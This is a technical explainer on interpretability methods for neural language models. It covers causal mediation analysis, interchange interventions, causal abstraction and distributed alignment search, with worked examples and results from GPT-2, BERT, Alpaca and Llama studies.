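In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought natural effects into the study of language models to find which parts of GPT-2 carry gender stereotypes about occupations. They measured bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14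 − 1, or about 92.6.

They built 2,873 such prompts from 17 sentence templates and 169 occupations and ran them through five sizes of GPT-2. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training. They then measured the NIE of neurons at the position of the occupation word by running the model on "nurse" with one neuron, or a group of them, set to the value it had for "man".

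Changing about 4% of the neurons together was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. Over half of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer. The neurons had very little effect when changed one at a time. In GPT-2 small, their separate natural indirect effects added up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 when all the neurons were changed at once. Vig and colleagues concluded that the neurons amplify one another's effects.

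Part of that gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio of two probabilities. Adding a fixed amount to one of the underlying logits multiplies this ratio by a fixed factor. If two neurons each multiply the ratio by 10, each has an effect of 9 alone, for a sum of 18, but together they multiply the ratio by 100, an effect of 99. On a logarithmic scale, their effects would add up. In general, interaction depends on the scale used to measure the output. For example, an output of exp(x + 2m), with m = x, has an interaction of about 11 when x goes from 0 to 1, but its logarithm has none.

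To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model could continue this with "was caring" if "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and used the attention weights from that pronoun to the rest of the sentence as mediators. In GPT-2 small, changing ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and the first six heads the search picked were in two neighboring middle layers. In all but the smallest model, more of the effect passed through the attention heads than around them.

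The effects here were much smaller. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 0.25, so the swap raised the ratio by a quarter. This average covers the 87 sentences left after the researchers dropped those with negative or weak total effects. Across all 160 sentences, it was 0.115.

The heads seemed to work almost independently. Their separate NIEs added up to within about 11% of their joint effect in every size of GPT-2, and the NDE and NIE together came close to the total effect. Vig and colleagues called the second result surprising for such a nonlinear model. They traced it to a condition that statisticians call no interaction:

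Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The left side is the total indirect effect and the right side is the NIE, so the two patching directions give the same answer when the condition holds. To check the condition, they computed both sides for every head on every sentence and fitted a line. The slope was 1.04 and the intercept 0.00, so the two sides agreed well on average. But the fit explained only 78% of the variance, so the two sides often differed for a particular head on a particular sentence.

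This check covers a favorable case. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the result to the inputs, since changing one pronoun changes the activations only slightly and so limits interaction. The small effects also help, because multiplying 1 by 1.1 twice gives nearly the same result as adding 0.1 to it twice. With inputs that differ more, the condition can fail badly enough to change which components seem important.

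The results were less consistent in other kinds of models. The same analysis of BERT, which fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one, found either a few dominant attention heads or an effect spread across many heads, depending on how the researchers scored the possible continuations.

### Holding the mediator at a chosen value

Natural effects describe how a behavior arises on the inputs a researcher has chosen. Pearl calls this the descriptive use of a direct effect and contrasts it with a prescriptive use, which predicts what will happen if someone fixes the mediator. For example, a developer who plans to clamp a direction linked to refusal at one value for every prompt might ask how much the model's answer will still change when a harmless request becomes a harmful one. The developer needs the CDE at the clamped value, because the NDE leaves the direction at a different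 value for each prompt.

The CDE at one mediator value is a poor guide to the CDE at others. In the worked example the CDE is 1 + 3m, so it is 1 with the mediator at 0, 4 at 1, 7 at 2 and 0 at −1/3. Robins and Richardson note that even when a mediator has only two possible values, the CDE can be zero at one and nonzero at the other. Researchers who conclude from a single CDE that an input has no direct effect may have picked a value where the effect happens to be zero. They need to report CDEs at several values, preferably across the mediator's range on real inputs.

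CDEs also have no indirect counterpart, because holding the mediator fixed blocks the indirect route and no choice of fixed value blocks the direct one. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) advises against subtracting the CDE from the total effect and calling the remainder indirect. In the example, the remainder with the mediator held at 2 is misleading because it is negative (6 − 7 = −1), although raising the mediator increases the output at both values of x.

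VanderWeele's decomposition, set out in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, shows more clearly what the remainder contains. It divides the total effect into the CDE, the NIE, the interaction defined above and a "reference interaction", which is the NDE minus the CDE. With the mediator held at 2, these are 7, 2, 3 and −6, which add up to the total effect of 6. The reference interaction corrects for holding the mediator at 2 when its value on the original input was 0.

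On any single prompt, the NDE equals the CDE at the mediator's value on the original input, which is why both are 1 in the table. The two can differ when averaged over many prompts. Pearl showed that in simple models the average NDE is an average of CDEs, weighted by how often the mediator takes each value on the original inputs. If the mediator in the example started at 0 on half the prompts and at 2 on the other half, the average NDE would be (1 + 7)/2 = 4, even though the NDE on each prompt would be either 1 or 7.

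An NDE measured on one set of prompts may not hold on new ones. If the mediator started at 2 on all the new prompts, the NDE would rise from 1 to 7 even though the network still computed the same function. The CDE would still be 1 + 3m, so someone who had measured CDEs at several values of m could have predicted the change. In a real network, the output also depends on the rest of the prompt, so CDEs measured on one kind of prompt may not hold for another.

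### Controlled effects in published research

Vig and colleagues mention one earlier study, by Zhao and Hastie in 2019, that used controlled direct effects to interpret machine learning models, but it covered only simple models and treated them as black boxes. Vig and colleagues chose natural effects because they wanted indirect effects, which show the role of a model's internal components. Later researchers mostly did the same. Ban and colleagues describe the framework as the total effect, the natural indirect effect and the natural direct effect, and cite studies that use it to examine grammatical agreement and negation. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) measures indirect effects to find the components behind a model's answers to arithmetic questions.

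Controlled direct effects seem to be rare in work on the internals of language models, at least under that name. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a type of question that tests models' causal reasoning, without measuring their activations.

Ablation studies nearly measure a controlled direct effect (CDE), though they don't use the term. They hold a component constant, at zero or at its average, but usually compare the result with the intact model's output on the same input. In the worked example, zeroing the mediator when x is 1 lowers the output from 6 to 1, a drop of 5. A CDE instead compares the ablated outputs for the two inputs, which are 1 and 0. Researchers who have already ablated a component on pairs of matched prompts could therefore compute the CDE at that constant without running the model again.

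## What does an interchange intervention test that an ablation does not?

Ablation and mediation analysis measure how much the output changes when a researcher alters part of a network. An interchange intervention tests whether the output changes to the specific answer the researcher predicted from a hypothesis about the network's algorithm.

### One swap, step by step

In the hierarchical equality task, the input is four objects, and the answer is True if (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4). In other words, either both pairs match or neither does. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a small network on this task until it answered every test case correctly. They then asked whether it works out the two equalities separately before comparing them. An interchange intervention on such a network has five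 steps:

1. Propose a high-level model. This one has two intermediate variables, left equality (x1 = x2) and right equality (x3 = x4), and outputs True if they have the same value.
2. Align each variable with a part of the network, for example four neurons for left equality and four others for right equality.
3. Choose a base input and a source input, such as (A, A, B, C) and (D, E, F, F). Each has exactly one matching pair, so the answer to both is False.
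4. Swap one variable in both systems. Left equality is False on the source, so the researcher runs the high-level model on the base with left equality fixed at False. The researcher then runs the network on the base with the left-equality neurons fixed at the values they had on the source.
5. Compare the outputs. In the high-level model both equalities are now False, so the output is True. The network passes if it also outputs True.

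Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that the network passes:

IIA = (swaps where the network's output matches the high-level model's) / (all swaps tested)

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just ordinary accuracy.

### Why this is a risky prediction

Neither input produces True without the swap, just as neither produced "Kristi" in the indirect object example. A second source, (D, D, E, E), rules out more explanations. Its left pair matches, like the base's, so swapping left equality should leave the answer at False. The table shows what the two swaps would do if the chosen neurons held something other than left equality.

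| What the neurons hold | Output with source (D, E, F, F) | Output with source (D, D, E, E) |
|---|---|---|
| Left equality | True | False |
| Right equality | True | True |
| The first object | True | True |
| The final answer | False | True |
| Nothing that later layers use | False | False |

Only left equality gives True for the first swap and False for the second. An ablation could not distinguish the first four rows, because the researcher can predict only that the network will make more mistakes, and removing any of the four could cause that. A damaged network that guessed at random would pass both swaps a quarter of the time, but would pass ten swaps in a row only about once in a thousand tries.

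*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) describes an experiment in which the two standards lead to different conclusions. The experiment swapped intermediate states within 16 pairs of spatial problems in a model that handles images and text, at eight places in the network and three positions in the input, for 384 swaps in all. Thirteen answers changed, so the swaps had some effect, but none changed to the answer that the high-level model gave. In a control, patching a run with its own state left the answer unchanged in all 128 trials.

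A network can also answer every input correctly and still fail. Geiger, Wu and colleagues give an example that computes "x1 and x2", with 1 for True and 0 for False. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs True if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose the researcher aligns h₁ with the first input, then runs the network on the base (0, 1) with h₁ set to its value from the source (1, 1). In the high-level model, this swap makes both inputs True, so the output should be True. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the output is False.

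But a failed interchange test shows only that the algorithm does not fit the network under the alignment tried, and another alignment might work. Here, each neuron mixes the two inputs because the weights rotate them by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the hidden values back before swapping them and forward again afterwards, the network passes every test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues search for such rotations by gradient descent.

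### What causal abstraction means

The general theory behind the test predates its use on language models and applies to any pair of causal models. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of 99 voters in three groups of 33, whose votes depend on which of two advertisements a campaign runs. The low-level model has a variable for every voter, while the high-level model has only the number of yes votes in each group and the winner.

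An abstraction map, written τ, translates each complete state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level one, in this case by counting. It also determines which interventions have a translation. Fixing the votes of all 33 members of a group fixes that group's count, so it translates into an intervention on the count. Fixing one person's vote does not, because the count still depends on the other 32. If ω(i) is the translation of a low-level intervention i, the high-level model is an abstraction when, for every i that has a translation,

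τ(low-level model after i) = high-level model after ω(i)

If a researcher fixes the votes, lets the election run and then counts, the result must be the same as if they had fixed the counts directly. This condition would fail if one voter had a veto, because two elections with the same counts could then have different winners.

Beckers and Halpern wanted a stricter definition because an earlier one, exact transformation, was too permissive. It let researchers choose the translation of interventions separately from the translation of states. It also let them restrict the interventions and inputs so far that two unrelated models counted as abstractions of each other. In the stricter definition, the state translation, τ, also determines how interventions translate, and it must be able to reach every high-level state. Constructive abstraction, the version that researchers apply to neural networks,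 also requires each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups. Low-level variables that the high-level model ignores can go in a leftover group.

In a network, groups of neurons take the place of groups of voters, but there is no rule as obvious as counting for translating their activations. Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, derive the rule from the inputs. They run each input through both the network and the high-level model, then pair the resulting activations with the value of the high-level variable. If two inputs produce identical activations but different values of the variable, the alignment fails. They don't translate activations that no input produces, whereas Beckers and Halpern required a translation for every possible state.

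Interchange interventions use only values that the chosen neurons take on real inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) credits the argument for this restriction to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The source input and the high-level model together determine what a swapped-in value means, so there is always a definite prediction to check. Setting the left-equality neurons to zero usually has no such meaning, because zero may correspond to neither True nor False. The restriction applies only to the swapped-in values, though, so combining them with the rest of the base run may be as artificial as the combination that defines a natural direct effect.

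The definition requires a match on every intervention that has a translation. Geiger and colleagues checked every such intervention for a hierarchical equality network whose weights they had set by hand. With three possible objects, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs and 81² = 6,561 pairs of a base and a source. Swapping both equalities at once takes a base and two sources, which gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations. The network matched the algorithm every time. Nobody can run every input through a language model, so researchers test a sample and report the IIA.

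### Mediation and ablation as special cases

Geiger and colleagues show that mediation analysis and ablation can both be written as tests of very simple high-level models. For mediation, the model is a chain in which the input determines a variable Z and Z alone determines the output. The chain does not specify what Z represents. Under this model, replacing Z with its value from a source input should always produce the source's answer. If it does, the natural indirect effect (NIE) equals the total effect for every pair of inputs, and Z is a complete mediator.

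Measuring an NIE and running an interchange intervention use the same patch, so the two methods often differ only in what the researcher does with the output. In the earlier example, the base is (A, A, B, C), the source is (D, E, F, F), and the mediator is left equality. If True counts as 1 and False as 0, the total effect of changing the base into the source is 0, because both answers are False. The NIE is 1, because swapping left equality alone gives True. The natural direct effect is also 1, and the interaction is −2. A mediation analysis would report these effects, but a researcher needs the algorithm to know that neurons holding left equality should produce them.

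For ablation, the high-level model has an input, an output and a switch that indicates whether the researcher has removed the component. The output is the network's normal output when the switch is off and whatever degraded behavior the researcher expects when it is on. No variable represents the concept or its possible values.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition, built on Mueller and colleagues' *MIB* benchmark, that scored claims about circuits separately from claims about variables. A proposed circuit succeeds if patching everything outside it barely changes the network's predictions. A proposed variable succeeds if intervening on it in the high-level model has the same effect as intervening on the matching component of the network.

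### How to read an IIA score

An IIA of 0.60 would be poor on a task with two equally common answers and impressive on one with thirty. Geiger, Wu and colleagues balanced their data between True and False, so chance is about 0.50. They tested three high-level models of hierarchical equality, all of which give the right answer on every input. These are the scores for a network with 16 neurons per layer, when the search could use eight dimensions for each variable:

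| Intermediate variables in the high-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right equality | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The third model clearly fails the swap test in every layer. The first model fits perfectly in layer 1 but is at chance by layer 3, presumably because the network has by then merged the two equalities into an answer, leaving no separate left equality to swap. The scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best of three searches and was measured on the same pairs used for training.

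The 0.90 in the second row is probably too low. The test of the first model included swaps of left equality alone, and the network passed essentially all of them, so layer 1 has a near-perfect alignment for left equality that the search for the second model seems to have missed. A search can also inflate scores. In a network with random weights, Geiger, Wu and colleagues could not raise IIA above chance when the hidden layer was small, but they could when it was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The score of a learned alignment should therefore be compared both with chance and with the score from the same search on an untrained network.

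When the high-level model predicts the source's own answer, a researcher can also compare the swap with replacing the network's whole state at that point. Replacing the whole state produces the source's answer as often as the network gives it when run on the source without intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examined 1,103 cases in which swapping a learned direction had an excessive effect on the output. In 555 of them, the swap also produced the predicted answer significantly more often than replacing the whole state did. Information carried over from the source can't fully account for scores that high.

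The choice of input pairs matters as much as the baseline. If 90% of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, neurons that have no effect on the answer will score about 0.90, so researchers should report a separate score for the swaps that should change it.

Some pairs of inputs also cannot distinguish between particular hypotheses. Stanford AI Lab illustrates interchange interventions with a network that adds three numbers, using 1 + 3 + 5 as the base and 4 + 5 + 6 as the source. If the swapped part holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. The output should be 12 if the part holds only the first number (4 + 3 + 5) and also if it holds the sum of the last two (1 + 11), so this pair alone cannot distinguish between those two hypotheses.

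Mediation analysis has the same sensitivity. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) corrupted GPT-2 small's inputs with random noise and found that the amount of noise affected which components seemed important.

### What does 70% mean?

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm with an IIA of 70% is mostly right or could be a completely misleading description of the network. The IIA alone isn't enough to tell. If lucky matches are rare, the algorithm might describe the network perfectly on about 84% of inputs. A swap would then succeed only when both inputs came from that group, which happens about 70% of the time (0.84 × 0.84). Or the failures might be spread evenly, leaving no large group of inputs on which the algorithm is reliable. In the first case, a researcher who could recognize the 84% would have a dependable explanation of the network on those inputs.

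*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) deals with this by drawing a graph in which each input is a point and a line joins two inputs if swaps between them succeed for every variable. It then looks for groups in which every pair is joined. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) proposes reporting the largest distance between the two systems over all interventions, so that an average doesn't hide the worst failure. This measure suits safety claims better than an average does, but a single bad swap can make a mostly accurate algorithm look useless.

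### Rival algorithms with high scores

Even an IIA of 100% does not show that the algorithm is the only one that fits. Some high-scoring alternatives are compatible with each other, such as "left and right equality" and "left equality only", because the second leaves out part of the first. Others are incompatible because they imply different things about what the network represents.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". A high-level model with a variable for whether the first word entails the second reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9. But inside the subspace aligned with that variable, they found a smaller part that carried the identity of a word, with an IIA of 0.98. They concluded that the subspace stored the two words themselves.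 Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the original test could not distinguish storing the words from computing the relation. The same check on the hierarchical equality network scored only 0.51, which supports the claim that the network computes equality.

This kind of ambiguity seems to be common, at least in small networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several algorithms could fit the same network, and that a single algorithm could fit different subspaces of it. It considers dropping the demand for a unique explanation and requiring only that an explanation help people predict or control the network. This may be enough for forecasting if the rival algorithms agree about the inputs of interest. If they disagree on a new kind of input, high scores on the old inputs give no reason to trust one over another. Flexible alignments make the problem worse,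 because sufficiently flexible ones have been proven able to fit almost any algorithm.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

A network might also use more than one algorithm, in which case no single high-level model will score well. Pîslar and colleagues studied this in a GPT-2 small model they trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They tested seven high-level models, each with one intermediate variable that held one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three.

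Interchange interventions could swap each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, so the network had not started adding. By layer 11, only the total was left. In the layers between, the causal models with a single number or a sum of two numbers were only partly accurate, though the sum of the first two scored better than the other two-number sums. This makes sense because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't use the third number while processing the second.

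The causal model whose variable holds the full total had perfect IIA at every layer, but Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial. It predicts only that the swap will produce the source's answer and doesn't explain how the network adds. That prediction is true whenever the swapped part carries everything later layers need.

They therefore built combined causal models, which assign different inputs to different algorithms. For example, a combined model might add the first two numbers first if x is 3 or less, add the last two first if x is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once if x is larger. They found the groups of inputs with a greedy search. For each algorithm, the search ranks inputs by how well their swaps with other inputs succeed, then adds them to a group until the group's IIA would fall below a chosen threshold. It keeps the largest group, removes those inputs and repeats. Any leftover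 inputs go to the trivial model. The combined model's strength is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model.

Combining algorithms helped most when the threshold was strict. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated 64 logical expressions built from "not", "and" and "or". When Pîslar and colleagues required every swap within a group to succeed, single algorithms covered at most about half of the expressions, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80% of swaps to succeed, single algorithms already covered all the expressions, so combining them brought no benefit. The addition task showed the same pattern.

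Some improvement was likely whatever the network does, because the search chose the groups using the same swaps it then scored, and it counted only swaps within a group. Both tasks are small enough to test every input, so the result did not have to hold on unseen ones. The search also returns a list of inputs for each algorithm, without a rule such as "x is 3 or less". To forecast a language model's behavior on a new prompt, a researcher would first need a way to tell which algorithm the model would use.

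## How does distributed alignment search find a variable spread over many neurons?

To run an interchange intervention, a researcher has to decide which numbers to swap. In the small network that computes "x₁ and x₂", swapping a single neuron failed because the weights had mixed the two inputs across both neurons. Trained networks often mix variables like this because training rewards correct outputs, whether or not each variable has its own neuron. Apart from some details of the rescaling step, a researcher could rotate a transformer's residual stream, adjust every weight matrix that reads from it or adds to it, and get the same outputs. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that researchers also expect the stream to carry more variables at once than it has dimensions.

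Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for directions instead of individual neurons. It finds them by gradient descent, using the high-level model's answers as the training signal.

### Rotate, swap, rotate back

The researcher first picks a place in the network, such as the residual stream at one layer and one token, and a number k, the size of the subspace to look for. Write h_b and h_s for the activations at that place on the base and the source, each d numbers long. An orthogonal matrix R, whose d rows are perpendicular vectors of length 1, turns each activation into d new coordinates without stretching it. The researcher replaces the first k of the base's new coordinates with the source's, rotates back, and lets the remaining layers finish the run. The patched activation is

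h* = Rᵀ[P R h_s + (I − P) R h_b]

Here P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, I − P does the opposite, and the transpose Rᵀ undoes R. If r₁ to r_k are the first k rows of R, the same activation is

h* = h_b + Σ (rᵢ · (h_s − h_b)) rᵢ, summed over i = 1 to k

The second form shows that only the first k rows matter. Some recent studies learn just those rows, including *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which examines how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts.

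For each training pair, the researcher also makes the swap in the high-level model and records its answer, y*. The loss is

L(R) = −Σ log p(y* | base input b, activation set to h*), summed over the training pairs

where p is the probability that the network gives to y* after the patch. Gradient descent adjusts R to lower this loss and leaves the network's weights alone, so it can only exploit structure that the network already has. If the high-level model has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates.

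### A two-dimensional example

In the "x₁ and x₂" network, swapping h₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) left the sum h₁ + h₂ at 1.54, below the threshold of 1.8, so the network did not give the predicted answer, True.

A rotation by 20 degrees gives the coordinates y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂. Swapping y₁ works as follows:

| | Base (0, 1) | Source (1, 1) | Base after the swap |
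|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons (h₁, h₂) | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0.60, 1.28) | (0.60, 1.28) |
| Rotated coordinates (y₁, y₂) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The sum is now 1.88, and the network outputs True.

DAS finds the angle by gradient descent on the loss. Suppose the network's probability of True is 1/(1 + e^−(h₁ + h₂ − 1.8)). With no rotation, this probability is 0.43 after the swap and the loss is 0.83. At 20 degrees the probability is 0.52 and the loss is 0.65, so gradient descent turns the matrix in the right direction. Training on this pair alone would turn it too far, because the loss keeps falling until 32.5 degrees, where it is 0.62. At that angle, a swap with base (1, 1) and source (1, 0) fails. The first input is the same in both, so the answer should stay True, but the swap lowers h₁ + h₂ to 1.58, which is below 1.8 and makes the answer False.

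The training pairs therefore need to include swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. Even a perfect score does not determine the direction exactly, because all 16 possible swaps succeed at any angle between about 14 and 23 degrees.

### The first results

DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00 for the two equalities in the first layer of the hierarchical equality network. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with the closest alignment to individual neurons, IIA fell to 0.73. The best block of adjacent neurons scored 0.60. In BERT, they looked for two variables at once: whether a sentence contained a negation and whether one word entailed another. DAS again reached 1.00, in layer 9, compared with 0.51 for the closest neuron alignment.

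The block search was a weak baseline because it tried only 32 alignments in the first task and five in BERT. Geiger, Wu and colleagues estimated that testing every set of 16 neurons in a layer of 32 would take 600 million seconds, or about 19 years, while DAS took 502 seconds. *PLOT* (2026) does much better than the block search by matching variables to individual neurons, without learning a rotation. It reached an average IIA of 0.993 on test pairs for the equality task, against 0.997 for DAS. The block search's score of 0.60 may therefore be due more to the search method than to how the network stores equality.

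### Learning the size of the subspace

In its original form, DAS needs a separate run for every k that the researcher wants to try. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with Boundless DAS. It replaces the sharp cut-off at k with a movable boundary, b, and gives the i-th rotated coordinate a weight of

mᵢ = 1/(1 + e^((i − b)/β))

The patched coordinate is mᵢ times the source's value plus (1 − mᵢ) times the base's. With b = 3 and β = 1, the weight mᵢ is 0.88 for the first coordinate, 0.5 for the third and 0.12 for the fifth. Because these weights change smoothly with b, gradient descent can move the boundary while it learns the rotation. Lowering β during training sharpens the boundary. At β = 0.1, the first weight is almost exactly 1 and the fifth almost exactly 0. For testing, the researcher rounds every weight to 0 or 1. Each variable after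 the first has a second boundary where its block begins.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. The prompt gave two amounts and an item's price, and instructed the model to say yes only if the price was between the two amounts. They compared four high-level models that all solve the task. The first stores whether the price is above the lower bound, the second stores the results of both boundary checks, the third stores the midpoint of the two bounds, and the fourth stores the pair of bounds.

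Suppose the base has bounds of 4 and 8 dollars and a price of 3, and the source has bounds of 1 and 5 and a price of 6. The answer to both is no. The base's price is too low, but the source's price passes its lower check. Replacing the base's lower-check result with the source's should therefore change the base's answer to yes.

The table shows the highest IIA across the layers and token positions tested. The last three rows show results for an alignment tested on a kind of prompt that was not in its training data.

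| Prompts | Variable | Task accuracy | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Lower check | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Original | Both checks | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Original | Midpoint | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Original | Pair of bounds | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Different bounds | Lower check | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant text at the start | Both checks | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Answers "True" and "False" | Both checks | 0.84 | 0.83 |

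The boundary checks clearly fit better than the other two variables, for which even a random rotation scores about 0.60. In successful runs, each variable took up 5–10% of the activation, or roughly 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions.

The transfer results are good evidence that the alignment does not depend on one wording. For the first of these tests, the researchers trained with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49, then switched to 2.51 and 5.51 without changing the rotation. GPT-4 wrote the 20 prefixes used as irrelevant text. But all of these prompts require the same simple comparison, and Alpaca remained good at it throughout.

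Wu and colleagues also ran the test on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered incorrectly and found an IIA of 0.71. They suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these prompts but narrowly misses the right answer. If so, identifying the mechanism would not be enough to predict the errors. But 0.71 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a swap can count as a success even if it has no effect. The model then keeps its wrong answer, and in a yes/no task that is the expected answer whenever the swap should have flipped the correct one.

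### How DAS compares with other methods

*MIB*, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares ways of locating variables. In one task, the model answers a multiple-choice question, and the variable is the position of the right option. If the right option is second in the base and fourth in the source, swapping the position should produce the base's fourth label, while swapping the answer itself would produce the source's fourth label. Another task uses facts about cities to test whether a swap can change, say, the continent without changing the language.

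These are the IIA percentages for Llama-3.1-8B at the best layer:

| What the researcher swaps | Option position | Continent | Country | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 91 | 83 | 64 | 65 |
| Selected neurons | 73 | 80 | 59 | 58 |
| Selected principal components | 74 | 74 | 54 | 56 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 65 | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Whole activation | 68 | 62 | 53 | 45 |

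DAS scores highest in every column. Mueller and colleagues do not find this surprising, because DAS is the only method here that builds its directions from the high-level model's answers. The others use those answers only to choose among directions they already have. For the city variables, DAS has only a small lead over selected neurons. A score of 64 is also modest, because half of the city swaps should leave the answer unchanged. For the carry, Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success in Llama and chance-level results in Gemma. The models may not compute a carry, or they may store it in a form that a linear subspace cannot capture.

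Newer methods roughly match or beat DAS on parts of the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that adding a nonlinear function to the alignment raised the country score from 64 to 79, though the task's organizers want more controls because a flexible map might itself compute the variable. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) presents a method that learns its features without the high-level model and uses that model only to select among them. The method beat DAS on the continent variable and came within two points of it on the benchmark's other city and multiple-choice variables in Llama.

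Muratore and Mathis kept the linear subspace but changed where the training answers come from. The researcher lists the possible answers and a rule for transferring them, such as "give the base the source's option position", and the method reads the source's position from the model's own probabilities. The method matched DAS on the benchmark with the same amount of data and training, without needing the correct answers. It could be useful for studying errors, since it can also train on prompts that the model gets wrong.

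Researchers have also applied DAS to more varied questions. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare how models process syntax in different languages. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses it to test whether differences in number and unit separately affect a model's judgment of which quantity is larger.

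### Three explanations for a pronoun

Models often choose the wrong pronoun when a text mentions two people. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses Boundless DAS to study why. In one prompt, a technician goes by "they", the next sentence describes a customer as "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. The model will answer "they" if it links each pronoun to the right person, "she" if it repeats the most recent pronoun, and "he" if it follows a stereotype about technicians.

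The researchers wrote a high-level model for each of these mechanisms and searched for all three in six language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. At the best layer, IIA ranged from 0.60 to 1.00. These scores alone do not show that the mechanisms occupy three separate subspaces, because two of the mechanisms predict the same pronoun on many prompts.

To check, Trinley and colleagues froze each learned rotation and tested it on datasets where the mechanisms predict different answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rotation for recency scored 0.90 on the dataset meant to isolate it, while the rotations for linking and stereotype scored 0.32 and 0.39. But the linking and stereotype rotations tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, in Qwen and in the other models. The evidence for a distinct recency mechanism is therefore much stronger than the evidence that linking and stereotype are separate.

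The paper also reports that the three mechanisms together account for 91–99.5% of model behavior. To get this figure, the researchers patched the whole residual stream rather than the DAS subspaces, recorded the probabilities of the three pronouns, and fitted a formula with a weight for each mechanism. The percentages measure how similar the formula's probabilities are to the recorded ones, not the share of answers it gets right. It is easy to score well on this measure. The stereotype mechanism alone reached between 87% and 99%, and leaving out the linking mechanism changed the result by at most 2.4 percentage points.

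### Choices that change the result

A DAS score depends heavily on which layer and token the researcher searches. For the two BERT variables, the best IIA was 0.67 in layer 7, 1.00 in layer 9 and 0.92 in layer 11. In Alpaca, scores peaked just after the price, dropped over the next few tokens, and rose again at the last token. Wu and colleagues infer that the model finishes the boundary checks near the price and later copies the results to the position where it answers. A search at only one of the tokens in between would have missed most of this pattern.

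IIA also depends on the size of the subspace. In the equality network with 16 neurons per layer, one dimension per variable gave an IIA of 0.88 and eight gave 1.00. A larger subspace does not always help, since swapping it may also transfer information about other variables. Swapping the whole activation, which is the largest possible subspace, scored 23 points below DAS on the option position.

The choice of training and test pairs can hide a failure. In the two-neuron network, swapping the unrotated h₁ fails on one of the 16 pairs. Without that pair in the test set, h₁ would have a perfect score.

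DAS can also settle on a poor rotation, depending on its random starting values. The 2023 studies ran each search three times and reported the best result. This is reasonable for finding out whether a good alignment exists, but picking the best of many attempts inflates the score. Suppose useless subspaces pass half of all swaps on average, and a researcher tests each on 100 pairs. If the researcher tries every combination of seven layers, ten positions and three starting points, the best of the 210 scores will be about 64%, assuming the attempts are independent.

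### Controls for a DAS study

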